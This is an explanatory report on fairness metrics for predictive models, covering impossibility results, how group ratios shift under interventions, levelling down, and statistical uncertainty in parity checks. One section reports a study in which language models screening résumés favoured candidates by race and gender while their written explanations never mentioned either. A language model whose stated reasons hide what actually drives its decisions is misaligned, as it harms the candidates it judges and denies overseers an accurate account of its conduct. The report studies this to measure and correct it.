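Relaxing the conditions slightly does not help much. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can nearly meet all three only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Matsui Smola and Smola give a formula for how close to equal or perfect these must be. Suppose the bank's score is calibrated and the two groups' average scores differ by at most 0.02, both among applicants who repay and among those who default. If the groups' base rates are 0.20 apart, the average distance between an applicant's score and label can be at most 0.02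 / 0.20 = 0.10. A score that accurate would be about as informative as one that gave every applicant either a 5% or a 95% chance of repaying.

An intervention that calibrates the scores does not necessarily bring the precision ratio to 1. In an example from Garg and colleagues, two groups of 100 people each have 60 members above the threshold. In the orange group, 20 of them have a score of 0.5 and 40 have a score of 0.75, while in the blue group 40 have a score of 0.5 and 20 have a score of 0.75. The scores are calibrated, since each score means the same chance of repayment in both groups. Yet precision is 67% for the orange group and 58% for the blue group, because more of the orange group's members are well above the threshold. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) shows that precision can differ between groups even if every score is the person's true probability.

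### When both groups have the same threshold

The results so far rule out combinations of parities, but a theorem by Camp, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in July 2025, rules out even single ones. If a given score means the same in both groups, and the group with the higher base rate makes up a growing share of people as scores rise, no shared threshold can equalise selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates unless it selects everyone or no one. The theorem also applies to scores that are not probabilities, such as those on a ten-point scale.

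The theorem also covers negative predictions, which are correct no more often in the group with the higher base rate than in the other. It also works in reverse, so if one group has a higher selection rate, for example, it must have the higher base rate, and all the other differences follow.

Camp also proves that some of these gaps have a minimum size. Camp states the limits as pairs, and in each pair at least one must hold:

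- The ratio of selection rates (higher base rate group to lower) is at least the ratio of base rates, or the ratio of the shares not selected (lower to higher) is at least the ratio of the shares with negative labels.
- The ratio of false negative rates (lower to higher) is at least the ratio of base rates, or the ratio of false positive rates (higher to lower) is at least the ratio of the shares with negative labels.

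In the Fairlearn tutorial's COMPAS data, the base rate ratio is 1.34 and the ratio of the shares without a new arrest is 61% / 48%, or 1.27. Camp's second pair therefore requires white defendants to have a false negative rate at least 1.34 times that of black defendants, or black defendants to have a false positive rate at least 1.27 times that of white defendants, or both. The actual ratios are about 1.8 and 1.92, so both conditions hold. Each pair guarantees only one of its conditions because the other can fail at an extreme threshold. At a very high threshold, for instance, the model misses nearly all positive cases in both groups, so the ratio of false negative rates approaches 1.

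In the simulation from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the gaps in error rates also persist at every shared threshold, not only at 0.50.

The bank's original model had equal error rates and unequal base rates, so it must violate one of Camp's assumptions. If repaying applicants look alike in both groups and the model ignores group membership, it violates the assumption that a score means the same thing in both groups. An applicant from group B is less likely to repay than an applicant from group A with the same score, which is why precision was lower in group B from the start.

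Camp's theorem limits the possible interventions when a model meets the theorem's assumptions and the two groups' base rates differ. To bring the selection rate ratio or either error rate ratio to 1, the developer has to use separate thresholds, let the same score mean different things in the two groups, or change how scores are spread within the groups.

### Changing predictions and changing labels

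The argument so far assumes that the labels stay the same. Post-processing and in-processing meet this assumption because neither changes the data. Pre-processing may also leave the base rates unchanged, since a developer can reweight the training data or change its labels and still evaluate the finished model on other people with their original labels. In all these cases, the base rate ratio in the identity must be the same before and after the intervention.

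The situation is different if someone also rewrites the labels used for scoring. Suppose an analyst decides that 100 of the 140 people in group B who got loans from the original model and defaulted would have repaid on fairer terms. The analyst relabels them as repaying and leaves every prediction as it was. Group B's base rate rises from 30% to 40%, and the ratios change as follows:

| Ratio B/A | Original labels | Rewritten labels |
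|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Precision | 0.79 | 1.12 |
| True positive rate | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| False positive rate | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Selection rate | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The relabelling changed every ratio that uses labels. Only the selection rate ratio stayed the same, because no applicant gained or lost a loan. If the analyst had relabelled enough people to make the base rates equal, the impossibility results would not have applied.

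A reader can use the identity to detect a change of this kind in published results, even when a study does not report base rates. The reader multiplies the precision ratio by the selection rate ratio and divides by the true positive rate ratio, using the figures from before the intervention and then those from after it. If the two results differ by more than rounding or averaging can explain, the two sets of figures come from different labels or different people.

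A developer can also change base rates without relabelling anyone, by changing which people are in the data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues that resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The groups then appeared to be at parity on the usual measures. But a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from an audit study, which typically compares employers' responses to similar applicants from different groups.

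## How have the ratios moved when interventions were tested?

In several recent studies, the intervention moved a group ratio close to 1 and also changed the predictions for everyone. For example, a lending model reached parity between richer and poorer borrowers after it began to predict default for about ten times as many poorer borrowers. The studies in this section either score predictions against the original labels or have no labels. Interventions that rewrite the labels are a separate case.

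### Parity at a different rate

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, by Nithin Narla, tests Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a post-processing method that picks a separate threshold for each group. The paper reports eight evaluations, which draw on seven sources of data about defendants, earners, law students, borrowers, patients and school pupils. Narla ran the method with two goals, equal selection rates and equalized odds.

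For three of the evaluations, Narla gives the selection rate ratio before and after the method was used to equalise selection rates. The table shows the results for gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The last column shows the gap, in percentage points, between the groups with the highest and lowest selection rates.

| Data and groups | Positive prediction | Ratio | Selection rates | Largest gap |
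|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, minority to majority | Will pass the bar exam | 0.643 → 0.957 | about 63% and 98% → about 67% and 70% | 35.1 → 3.0 |
| Lending Club, lowest to highest income quarter | Will default | 2.778 → 0.973 | under 4% → about 40% in every quarter | 2.4 → 1.8 |
| Farm loans, partnerships to corporations | Will default | 0.653 → 1.042 | about 2% → 16% to 19% | 0.9 → 3.1 |

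Narla does not report the law school rates, but the ratio and the gap determine them. The minority rate is 0.643 times the majority rate and 35.1 points lower, so the majority rate is 0.351 / (1 − 0.643), or 98%. The ratio rose mainly because the model predicted success for far fewer majority students. Their rate fell by about 28 points, while the minority rate rose by about 4.

For Lending Club, an American online lender, the original ratio of 2.778 looks alarming, and it was larger than the real difference, since borrowers in the lowest income quarter defaulted 1.44 times as often as those in the highest. But the model predicted default for so few people that the largest gap in predicted default rates between income quarters was only 2.4 percentage points. After the intervention, the gap was 1.8 points, and the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, although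 only 20% of all borrowers defaulted. If the lender refused everyone predicted to default, low-income borrowers would be much worse off than before. With farm loans, the ratio moved closer to 1 while the largest gap more than tripled.

Narla reports no accuracy figures for the lending models, but selection rates limit how accurate they can be. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) shows that a group's selection rate and base rate cannot differ by more than the share of predictions that are wrong. The difference between the two rates is (FP − FN) / N, and the share of wrong predictions is (FP + FN) / N, which is at least as large. A model that predicts default for 40% of borrowers when 20% default is therefore wrong about at least 20% of them. Its accuracy is at most 80%, which the lender could match by predicting that everyone will repay.

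### Two changes at once

Narla acknowledges that these comparisons are flawed because they changed both the fairness requirement and how thresholds were chosen. The original models used the standard threshold of 0.5. From the thresholds that met the fairness goal, ThresholdOptimizer chose those with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive rate and the share of negative cases that the model gets right.

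The second change has a large effect when positive labels are rare. If 20% of borrowers default, one missed default lowers balanced accuracy as much as four false alarms do. For a model whose scores are accurate probabilities, the best single threshold is then 0.2 instead of 0.5. A lender that switched to balanced accuracy without any fairness requirement would also predict many more defaults. Its selection rate ratio would probably move toward 1, because a low enough threshold flags everyone in both groups.

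Narla's study cannot separate the two effects because it does not include a third model that maximised balanced accuracy with no fairness requirement. In another run on the same law school data, without race among the model's inputs, gradient boosting cut the gap in selection rates from 0.342 to 0.014, but its accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.75. A random forest cut the gap by about as much, from 0.336 to 0.012, and lost only 0.01 in accuracy. Near-equal selection rates were therefore possible with little loss of accuracy in these data, which suggests that the new objective caused much of the loss.

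The random forests had a further problem, because Narla chose the thresholds on the same records that had trained the models. A random forest can fit its training records almost perfectly, which makes its scores on them a poor guide to its scores on new records. In the data on school pupils, these thresholds widened the random forest's gap in selection rates between girls and boys from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla chose the thresholds on records held back from training, the gap shrank to 0.007.

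### When a better ratio means more missed students

*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied early warning systems, which colleges use to find new students who may not finish their programmes. Colleges often buy these systems from vendors and cannot inspect or retrain them, so the researchers tested six methods that work from outside the model. They used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario and reported results for 42,138 students whose records they had kept out of training. They tested the methods on their own imitation of the college's system, so the exact rates may not apply to the real one.

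A positive prediction here means the student is predicted to succeed. A false positive is a struggling student who is left off advisers' lists and gets no offer of help. A false negative is a student who would have succeeded without help but takes up an adviser's time.

One of the methods, Modification with Bias Scores (MBS), reverses predictions it identifies as biased. McConvey and colleagues set it to bring the groups' true positive rates within 0.05 of each other. The table compares women and men. Its precision and accuracy figures follow from the published rates, which imply that about 78% of women and 69% of men succeed.

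| Measure | Women | Men | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.88 → 0.96 | 0.77 → 0.91 | 1.14 → 1.05 |
| True positive rate | 0.97 → 1.00 | 0.93 → 1.00 | 1.04 → 1.00 |
| False positive rate | 0.56 → 0.84 | 0.41 → 0.73 | 1.38 → 1.14 |
| Precision | 0.86 → 0.81 | 0.84 → 0.75 | 1.03 → 1.08 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 → 0.82 | 0.83 → 0.77 | 1.03 → 1.06 |

With a tolerance of 0.8 to 1.25, the model passes four of the five checks before the intervention and all five after it. But after the intervention, it also misses many more of the students who do not succeed. About 308 of every 1,000 men do not succeed, and the number the model misses rises from about 125 to 226. Among every 1,000 women, the number missed rises from about 122 to 182. The false positive rate ratio improved because both groups' rates rose toward 1, where there is little room for them to differ.

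Before MBS, the women's and men's true positive rates were 0.035 apart, which already met the target. The 42 students whose gender was unknown, with a true positive rate of 0.67, were probably the group that did not meet it. MBS seems to have changed 4,842 predictions largely to close the gap for these students.

Another method, group-balanced conformal prediction (GBCP), had almost the opposite effect. The researchers adapted it to set a threshold for each group so that about half the group would be predicted to succeed. These are the results for domestic and international students:

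| Measure | Domestic | International | Ratio, domestic to international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.76 → 0.47 | 0.92 → 0.44 | 0.83 → 1.08 |
| True positive rate | 0.92 → 0.63 | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.94 → 1.26 |
| False positive rate | 0.44 → 0.16 | 0.56 → 0.09 | 0.78 → 1.89 |
| Precision | 0.80 → 0.88 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.89 → 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 → 0.70 | 0.90 → 0.56 | 0.89 → 1.24 |

The selection rate ratio moved closer to 1, while the false positive rate ratio moved much further away. The model now misses far fewer struggling students in both groups than it did before. But it misses struggling domestic students almost twice as often as struggling international ones, so the second ratio alone makes domestic students seem worse off. The drawback of the intervention is that the model flags more than half of all students, including half of the international students who would have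 succeeded. McConvey and colleagues estimate that a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would have to assign about 100 flagged students to each adviser, which would make the list useless for deciding whom to help first.

They call an intervention "fairness theatre" when it improves the figures on a college's dashboard but the errors students face stay the same or get worse. MBS is their clearest example.

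### Interventions that widened the gap or did nothing

The other methods had smaller effects on domestic and international students, and two of them increased the difference. All the ratios in the next table are domestic to international.

| Method | Predictions changed | Selection rate ratio | False positive rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 0 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
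| MBS | 76 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Bias mitigation | 706 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| GetFair | 942 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Reject option | 1,141 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| GBCP | 15,485 | 1.08 | 1.89 |

Bias mitigation and the reject option method both favour a group that they treat as disadvantaged, which in the researchers' versions was the smallest group. International students are the smaller group at this college, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised their false positive rate from 0.56 to 0.77. Although meant to favour international students, the change harmed those who were struggling, because more of them dropped off the advisers' lists.

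McConvey and colleagues then repeated the test, this time treating the group with the lowest selection rate as disadvantaged. The reject option method now narrowed the gap in selection rates from 16 percentage points to about 9, but the false positive rate for domestic students rose from 0.44 to 0.50. Bias mitigation changed no predictions, because other parts of the adapted method also depended on the disadvantaged group being a minority.

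GetFair came closest to modestly improving both ratios. It tunes a single threshold for all students, and here it lowered that threshold slightly. The selection rate for domestic students rose from 0.76 to 0.79 and their false positive rate from 0.44 to 0.50, while the rates for international students hardly changed. As with MBS, the false positive rate ratio moved toward 1 because the model missed more struggling students in the group where it had previously missed them less often.

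Failures like these are common in a larger test of combined methods. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) presents a toolkit of twelve interventions for use before, during and after training, and tests it on models that predict strokes within two years among 11,160 American patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The groups were combinations of race and sex. The study reports gaps, not ratios, and a positive change in the table means that the average gap grew.

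| Interventions used | Runs with a smaller selection rate gap | Runs with a smaller equalized odds gap | Average change in selection rate gap | Average change in equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 27% | 22% | +0.061 | +0.072 |
| Several | 26% | 26% | +0.159 | +0.163 |

The best combination, reweighting plus an ensemble trained on balanced samples, reduced a random forest's selection rate gap from 0.032 to 0.012 and its equalized odds gap from 0.063 to 0.014, with almost no change in accuracy. But someone who picked a combination without testing it would probably have made the gaps larger.

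The same methods had performed better on artificial data, where combinations reduced the equalized odds gap by 0.033 on average and single methods by 0.018. Souligne and colleagues had built each artificial dataset to contain a kind of bias that one of the methods was designed to correct. In the stroke data, nobody knew in advance which kinds of bias were present. The test patients also came from other states and later years than the training patients, were more often black (28% compared with 9%), and had strokes about twice as often.

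The size of the original gap may help predict whether an intervention will work. In Narla's tests, the selection rate gap narrowed in 9 of the 14 model-dataset combinations where it had been above 0.2, but widened in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 0.05. Most of the failures among the large gaps disappear when Narla leaves out very small groups. The evidence on small gaps is limited because the four cases come from only two lenders' datasets.

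### Changing the training data

Pre-processing can also change the rates for every group without bringing them closer together. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) compared several interventions on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The data came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patient records from a Boston hospital. A positive prediction means death, so a false positive is a predicted death that did not happen, and a false negative is a death the model did not predict.

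Reweighting the training data cut the false positive rate to nearly zero in every ethnic, gender and insurance group, but it also made the model miss most of the deaths. The typical true positive rate for an ethnic group was between about 0.15 and 0.45, compared with 0.70 to 0.96 for the original model and the other interventions. Relative differences between the groups also grew. With reweighting, the lowest true positive rate was about a third of the highest, compared with at least 73% for any of the alternatives.

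Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem because only 11% of the test patients died, and a model that predicted survival for everyone would have been 89% accurate. Judged only by accuracy or false positive rates, reweighting looked like one of the better interventions.

Al Noman and colleagues also tried a gentler method. They retrained only the last layers of the model, using a sample with equal numbers of patients from each combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance. They did not balance the number of deaths. False positive rates fell in all three insurance groups, while true positive rates stayed at about 0.8 or higher.

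| Insurance | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Ratio to Medicaid before | Ratio to Medicaid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | 0.23 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medicare | 0.31 | 0.23 | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| Other | 0.23 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The false positive rate dropped by more than a fifth in every group, but the ratios barely moved, so the intervention would seem to have done almost nothing if judged only by the ratios. The small change in the ratio for Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, could be due to rounding.

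Ratios between broad groups can also miss differences within those groups. After the retraining, the false positive rate was 0.28 for patients whose ethnicity the hospital recorded as "Other". Among the four largest combinations of gender and insurance within that group, the rate ranged from 0.21 to 0.37.

Another common suggestion is to collect more data, particularly about poorly represented groups. Tan and colleagues tested this with records from 12 American hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured the change in accuracy for each racial group. On average, the best choice of second hospital raised accuracy for black patients by 4.2 percentage points, and the worst choice lowered it by 4.1. Choosing a hospital with many black patients, a high proportion of black patients, or patients similar to those in the original hospital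 did not reliably help.

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with MIMIC-IV, treating emergency, urgent and elective admissions as separate sources. When they added data on emergency admissions to a model for urgent ones, accuracy fell by 0.042 for black patients and rose by 0.016 for white patients, while overall accuracy changed by only 0.001. They do not give the accuracy levels in each group, so the ratio of black to white accuracy is unknown, but it must have fallen. But the urgent admissions included only 17 black patients, so this result is fragile. The emergency admissions included 2,155 black patients. Adding data on urgent admissions to a model for emergency ones lowered accuracy by 0.021 for black patients and raised it by 0.001 for white patients.

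### Comparing selection rates without labels

Sometimes there are no labels to compare predictions with. An employer that uses a language model to screen job applications does not know how well the rejected candidates would have done, so it can compute only the selection rate ratio.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, avoided much of this difficulty by testing language models on identical résumés. They used 111 real résumés from information technology workers and changed only the name and pronouns, to suggest a candidate who was black or white and male or female. Differences in qualifications therefore could not explain a difference in selection rates between groups.

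All the prompts told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the interview rates for black and white candidates were less than 2 percentage points apart in the four open models that Karvonen and Marks later modified. The gaps grew to as much as 12 points when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They always favoured black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written explanations for references to race or gender, and had another model check them, but found none.

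The intervention changed the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while reading a text. The researchers compared activations for inputs that differed in race or gender to find a direction corresponding to each attribute. They then shifted every activation along that direction to a neutral midpoint. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The method worked even when the only clue to a candidate's race was membership of a college's alumni group.

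Average interview rates changed too, but not in the same direction for every model.

| Model | Average interview rate before | Average interview rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the removal of bias, but that cannot explain all of them. Moving one group's rate all the way to the other's changes the average by half the gap. The largest gap they found with any prompt was 15 points, so closing it could move the average by at most 7.5. The average for Gemma-3 12B rose by 13.5 points, which means the intervention also made the model more likely to recommend interviews in general.

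The study reports gaps but not the interview rate for each group. For Mistral, the largest racial gap was 11 points. If that gap and the average rate of 39.7% come from the same tests, the model originally recommended about 45% of black candidates and 34% of white candidates for interview, a white-to-black ratio of 0.76. After the intervention, both rates were close to 33%, so the gap closed almost entirely because the model recommended fewer black candidates.

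### Levelling down

Philosophers call it levelling down when equality comes from making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that fairness interventions often do this. The invented bank levelled down when it reached parity by refusing more applicants from group A, since group B gained no loans.

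Their main example is a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among black patients than among white ones. A hospital can improve the model's true positive rate for black patients by flagging more of the uncertain cases among them. This causes some unnecessary scans but catches more cancers. At some point there would be too many false alarms to justify flagging more patients, and a gap may still remain. The hospital could close that gap by flagging fewer white patients. The true positive rate ratio would then be 1, but more white patients would have undetected cancer and no black patient would be better off.

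Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why software tends to produce this solution. A requirement for equal rates does not specify what the rates should be, so developers usually ask for the most accurate model that meets it. Changing low-confidence predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain such predictions. Raising the rate in one group and lowering it in the other therefore closes the gap with the smallest loss of accuracy. Raising the lower rate all the way to the higher one would mean changing predictions made with higher confidence.

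They ran example code from Fairlearn and a similar toolkit, IBM's AI Fairness 360. In each case the gap narrowed partly because the better-off group's rate fell. They also cite research on image recognition in which most fairness methods lowered the average true positive rate in every group.

A falling rate alone does not establish levelling down. If a college can help only 500 students, it cannot offer more places to one group without taking some from another. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that are not needed to help the worse-off group, and they acknowledge that the usual fairness reports do not show which losses were needed. The law school result does not show this either. The predicted pass rate for majority students fell by about 28 points, although nothing in the data limits how many students a model can predict will pass. But the change to balanced accuracy, rather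 than the parity requirement, may have caused much of the fall.

Strict egalitarians can also defend levelling down, because they hold that inequality is bad in itself, so removing it improves a situation in at least one respect, even if nobody benefits. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that some machine learning researchers take a similar position because they believe nobody could adequately justify giving one group more prediction errors than another. But most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, and can reject levelling down when it does more harm than good. Equality may have indirect benefits, such as less stigma or resentment, but a developer who relied on these would need evidence that they outweighed the harm, which in the cancer example includes missed diagnoses.

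Mittelstadt and colleagues propose instead setting a minimum rate for every group. A hospital might require its model to find at least 80% of future cancers among both black and white patients. If the model found 80% in one group and 95% in the other, the ratio would be 0.84, and the hospital would have no reason to lower the higher rate. This approach usually lowers overall accuracy more than equalising the rates does, because it requires changing predictions made with fairly high confidence. The hospital would also have to choose the minimum and decide how many false alarms it could accept to reach it.

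## How much of a change is due to the method of calculation or to chance?

A ratio can change because an intervention worked, because of how an analyst calculated it, or because of which people happened to be in the test data. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, made this point about any evaluation that reports performance separately for each group. The results of such evaluations depend on a long series of choices, even though the concept is simple. For example, when the US standards agency NIST tested face recognition systems, the systems failed to match photographs of the same person more often for Asian people than for black or white people. NIST noted that this might be because the time between the two photographs differed across the groups.

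### The same predictions, different ratios

Suppose a model finds 98% of the positive cases in group A and 96% in group B. The true positive rate ratio is 0.98, which is close to parity. But the model misses 2% of the positive cases in group A and 4% in group B, a miss rate ratio of 2. Barocas and colleagues cite NIST's warning that people tend not to notice differences between numbers in the high nineties. They add that a miss rate often reflects the harm more directly. If a face recognition system controls the entrance to a workplace, doubling the miss rate doubles the number of employees it locks out.

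Differences avoid this problem, since the gap is 2 percentage points either way, but they can make large relative gaps look small when rates are low. In another of their examples, a system misses 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people. The difference is only 9 points, but a non-binary person is ten times as likely to be missed. Ratios of low rates can make a small gap look large, as with the Lending Club model, whose ratio of 2.778 came from a gap of 2.4 points. A ratio can also get worse when both groups gain by the same number of points. If an intervention cuts miss rates from 4% and 2% to 3% and 1%, the difference stays at 2 points, but the ratio rises from 2 to 3. Publishing both rates lets readers calculate the difference and the ratio.

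Switching which outcome counts as positive can change the conclusion about an intervention. After the invented bank intervened in group B and approved half the group, its model passed three of five checks with a tolerance of 0.8 to 1.25. The table compares those results with the ratios for the same decisions when the bank codes default as 1.

| Ratio B/A | Repayment coded as 1 | Default coded as 1 |
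|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.00 → 0.93 | 1.00 → 0.93 |
| Precision | 0.79 → 0.68 | 1.13 → 1.18 |
| True positive rate | 1.00 → 1.13 | 1.00 → 0.84 |
| False positive rate | 1.00 → 1.64 | 1.00 → 0.50 |
| Selection rate | 0.76 → 1.00 | 1.24 → 1.00 |
| Checks passed | 3 → 3 | 5 → 4 |

Every applicant gets the same decision whether repayment or default is coded as 1. The intervention seems to make no overall difference when repayment is coded as 1, but when default is coded as 1, the original model passes every check and the intervention makes it fail one.

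### Which group goes in the denominator?

Swapping the reference group turns a ratio of 0.5 into 2. This is harmless for a single ratio, but it can change the conclusion when someone averages several. If group A is the reference group and two tests give ratios of 0.5 and 2, the average is 1.25, so group B seems to have the higher rate. If group B is the reference group, the ratios become 2 and 0.5 and the average is still 1.25, so group A seems to have the higher rate. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios and converting back gives 1 in both cases.

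With more than two groups, an analyst has to choose which ones to compare. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* fixes the pair in advance, for example minority and majority law students. The ratio can then be above or below 1, and it compares the same groups before and after the intervention. Fairlearn instead divides the lowest rate by the highest. This requires no prior view about who might be disadvantaged, but the pair being compared may change after an intervention.

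Dividing the lowest rate by the highest also exaggerates chance differences, because it compares the two most extreme results. Suppose a model selects people at a true rate of 50% in every group, and the test data contain 100 people from each. The lowest rate divided by the highest will typically be about 0.89 with two groups, 0.79 with five and 0.73 with ten.

The problem is worse for combinations of attributes, such as white women over 60, because there are many combinations and few people in each. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure called differential fairness, which limits the ratio between every pair of groups. The measure's inventors stabilised the rates of small groups with a statistical prior, which works much like adding some imaginary cases to each group. But when there are many protected attributes,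 the prior largely determines the result.

A ratio has no finite value if the reference group's rate is zero. If a model makes no false positives in either group, the false positive rates are equal, but their ratio is 0 / 0. If it makes 2 false positives among 100 negative cases in group B and none among 100 in group A, the difference is 2 percentage points and the ratio is infinite. One common correction adds half a case to each group's counts of false positives and true negatives, which here gives a ratio of 5. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.24 to 103, which is too wide to show even which group has the higher rate. A rate can also be undefined. A group with no positive cases has no true positive rate, and a group in which the model selects nobody has no precision.

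### What tolerance bands leave out

The most widely used tolerance comes from employment guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies issued in 1978, *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under the "four-fifths rule", agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The rule covers race, sex and ethnic groups and applies to hiring, promotion and similar decisions.

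Under the exceptions in the official text, a smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying, while a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may look at a longer period or at results from similar employers. An employer can defend even a selection procedure with a clear adverse impact by showing that it has been properly validated, for instance by showing that it predicts job performance.

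Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule, had gone to the White House for review. According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, the commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind them. Employers can still be liable under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, for practices that affect groups unequally.

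Fairness software applies the rule more broadly. The default band of 0.8 to 1.25 in Wiśniewski and Biecek's package sets the same limit in both directions and for all five ratios, most of which are not in the guidelines. It also leaves out the exceptions. If an employer hires 8 of 20 men and 5 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.63 and the employer fails, but hiring two more women would raise it to 0.88. An employer that hires 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women passes at 0.90, although a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

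Whether a ratio falls within the band can also depend on whether it compares benefits or burdens. If a company hires 90% of men and 75% of women, the ratio of women's hiring rate to men's is 0.83, which passes, but the ratio of their rejection rates is 2.5, which fails. If it hires 10% of men and 7% of women, the hiring ratio fails at 0.70 and the rejection ratio passes at 1.03.

Bothmann and colleagues used a stricter band of 0.95 to about 1.05, which excludes gaps of nearly a fifth. But most test data are not precise enough for this band, and the band still does not account for how many people a gap affects.

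Counting the checks passed discards even more information. A ratio of 0.79 counts the same as a ratio of 0.10, and a fall from 0.81 to 0.79 changes the count while a fall from 0.79 to 0.30 does not. The count also gives each ratio equal weight, regardless of how much harm each kind of error causes. The five checks are not independent evidence, because the base rates link the ratios. Even a simulated world designed to be fair can fail some of the checks.

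### How far chance can move a ratio

A confidence interval shows how much a ratio could vary because of who was in the test data. Statisticians usually calculate it on the logarithmic scale, because a ratio cannot fall below 0 but has no upper limit. On this scale, 0.5 and 2 are equally far from 1, so swapping the groups does not affect the conclusion. For rates r₁ and r₂, based on n₁ and n₂ people, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

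√[(1 − r₁) / (n₁ × r₁) + (1 − r₂) / (n₂ × r₂)]

To get a 95% interval, the analyst multiplies the standard error by 1.96 and raises e to that power. The analyst then divides the ratio by the result to get the lower limit and multiplies the ratio by it to get the upper limit. In the standard error, n is the number of people in the measure's denominator, so for a false positive rate it is the number of people with negative labels.

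Suppose a model has a false positive rate of 0.10 in both groups, and each group has 100 negative cases. Each term under the square root is 0.90 / 10 = 0.09, so the standard error is √0.18, or 0.424. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.83, and e to the power of 0.83 is 2.30. Although the true ratio is 1, the measured one could easily be anywhere from 0.44 to 2.30. The table shows how the interval narrows with more data and how often a model with equal rates would fail a check by chance.

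| Negative cases per group | 95% interval around a ratio of 1 | Fails 0.8 to 1.25 | Fails 0.95 to 1.053 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.44 to 2.30 | 60% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.77 to 1.30 | 10% | 70% |
| 26,000 | 0.95 to 1.05 | under 0.1% | 5% |

The upper limit in the last column is 1 / 0.95. Keeping the interval below exactly 1.05 would take about 29,000 negative cases per group, and few fairness datasets are that large. The Fairlearn tutorial's COMPAS data contain about 1,520 black and 1,280 white defendants with no new arrest. The ratio of the two groups' false positive rates is 1.92, with an interval of about 1.70 to 2.16, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. However, the sample is too small to confirm that a ratio is within 5% of parity.

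Precision also depends on which form of a measure the analyst reports. In the earlier example, with 1,000 positive cases in each group, the true positive rate ratio of 0.98 has an interval of 0.96 to 0.99, while the miss rate ratio of 2 has an interval of 1.18 to 3.40. The second interval is much wider because there were only 20 misses in one group and 40 in the other.

The ratios before and after an intervention usually come from the same people, so their errors are related, and checking whether their separate intervals overlap can give the wrong answer. A better method is to draw people at random from the test data, with repeats allowed, until the new sample is as large as the original. The analyst calculates both ratios on that sample, records the change, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of these changes shows how uncertain the measured change is. Barocas and colleagues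 recommend methods that account for chance over comparisons of point estimates, especially when an evaluation is meant to confirm a disparity and not just explore the data.

### Groups of one and seven

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* shows how very small groups can affect a fairness measure. Its COMPAS test data include 1,235 defendants, of whom seven are Asian and one is Native American, so the model's selection rate for Native Americans can only be 0 or 100%. Narla's main results use the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates, with no minimum group size. In every COMPAS result, either the Asian or the Native American group has the highest or lowest rate.

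Narla repeated the calculation using only groups with at least 30 people in the test data. This removed eight defendants from the COMPAS data and 30 of 20,000 people from Folktables, a dataset drawn from a US census survey, which Narla used to test income predictions. The table shows the gap in selection rates before and after the method set group thresholds to equalise the rates.

| Data and model | All groups | Groups of 30 or more |
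|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.385 → 0.187 |
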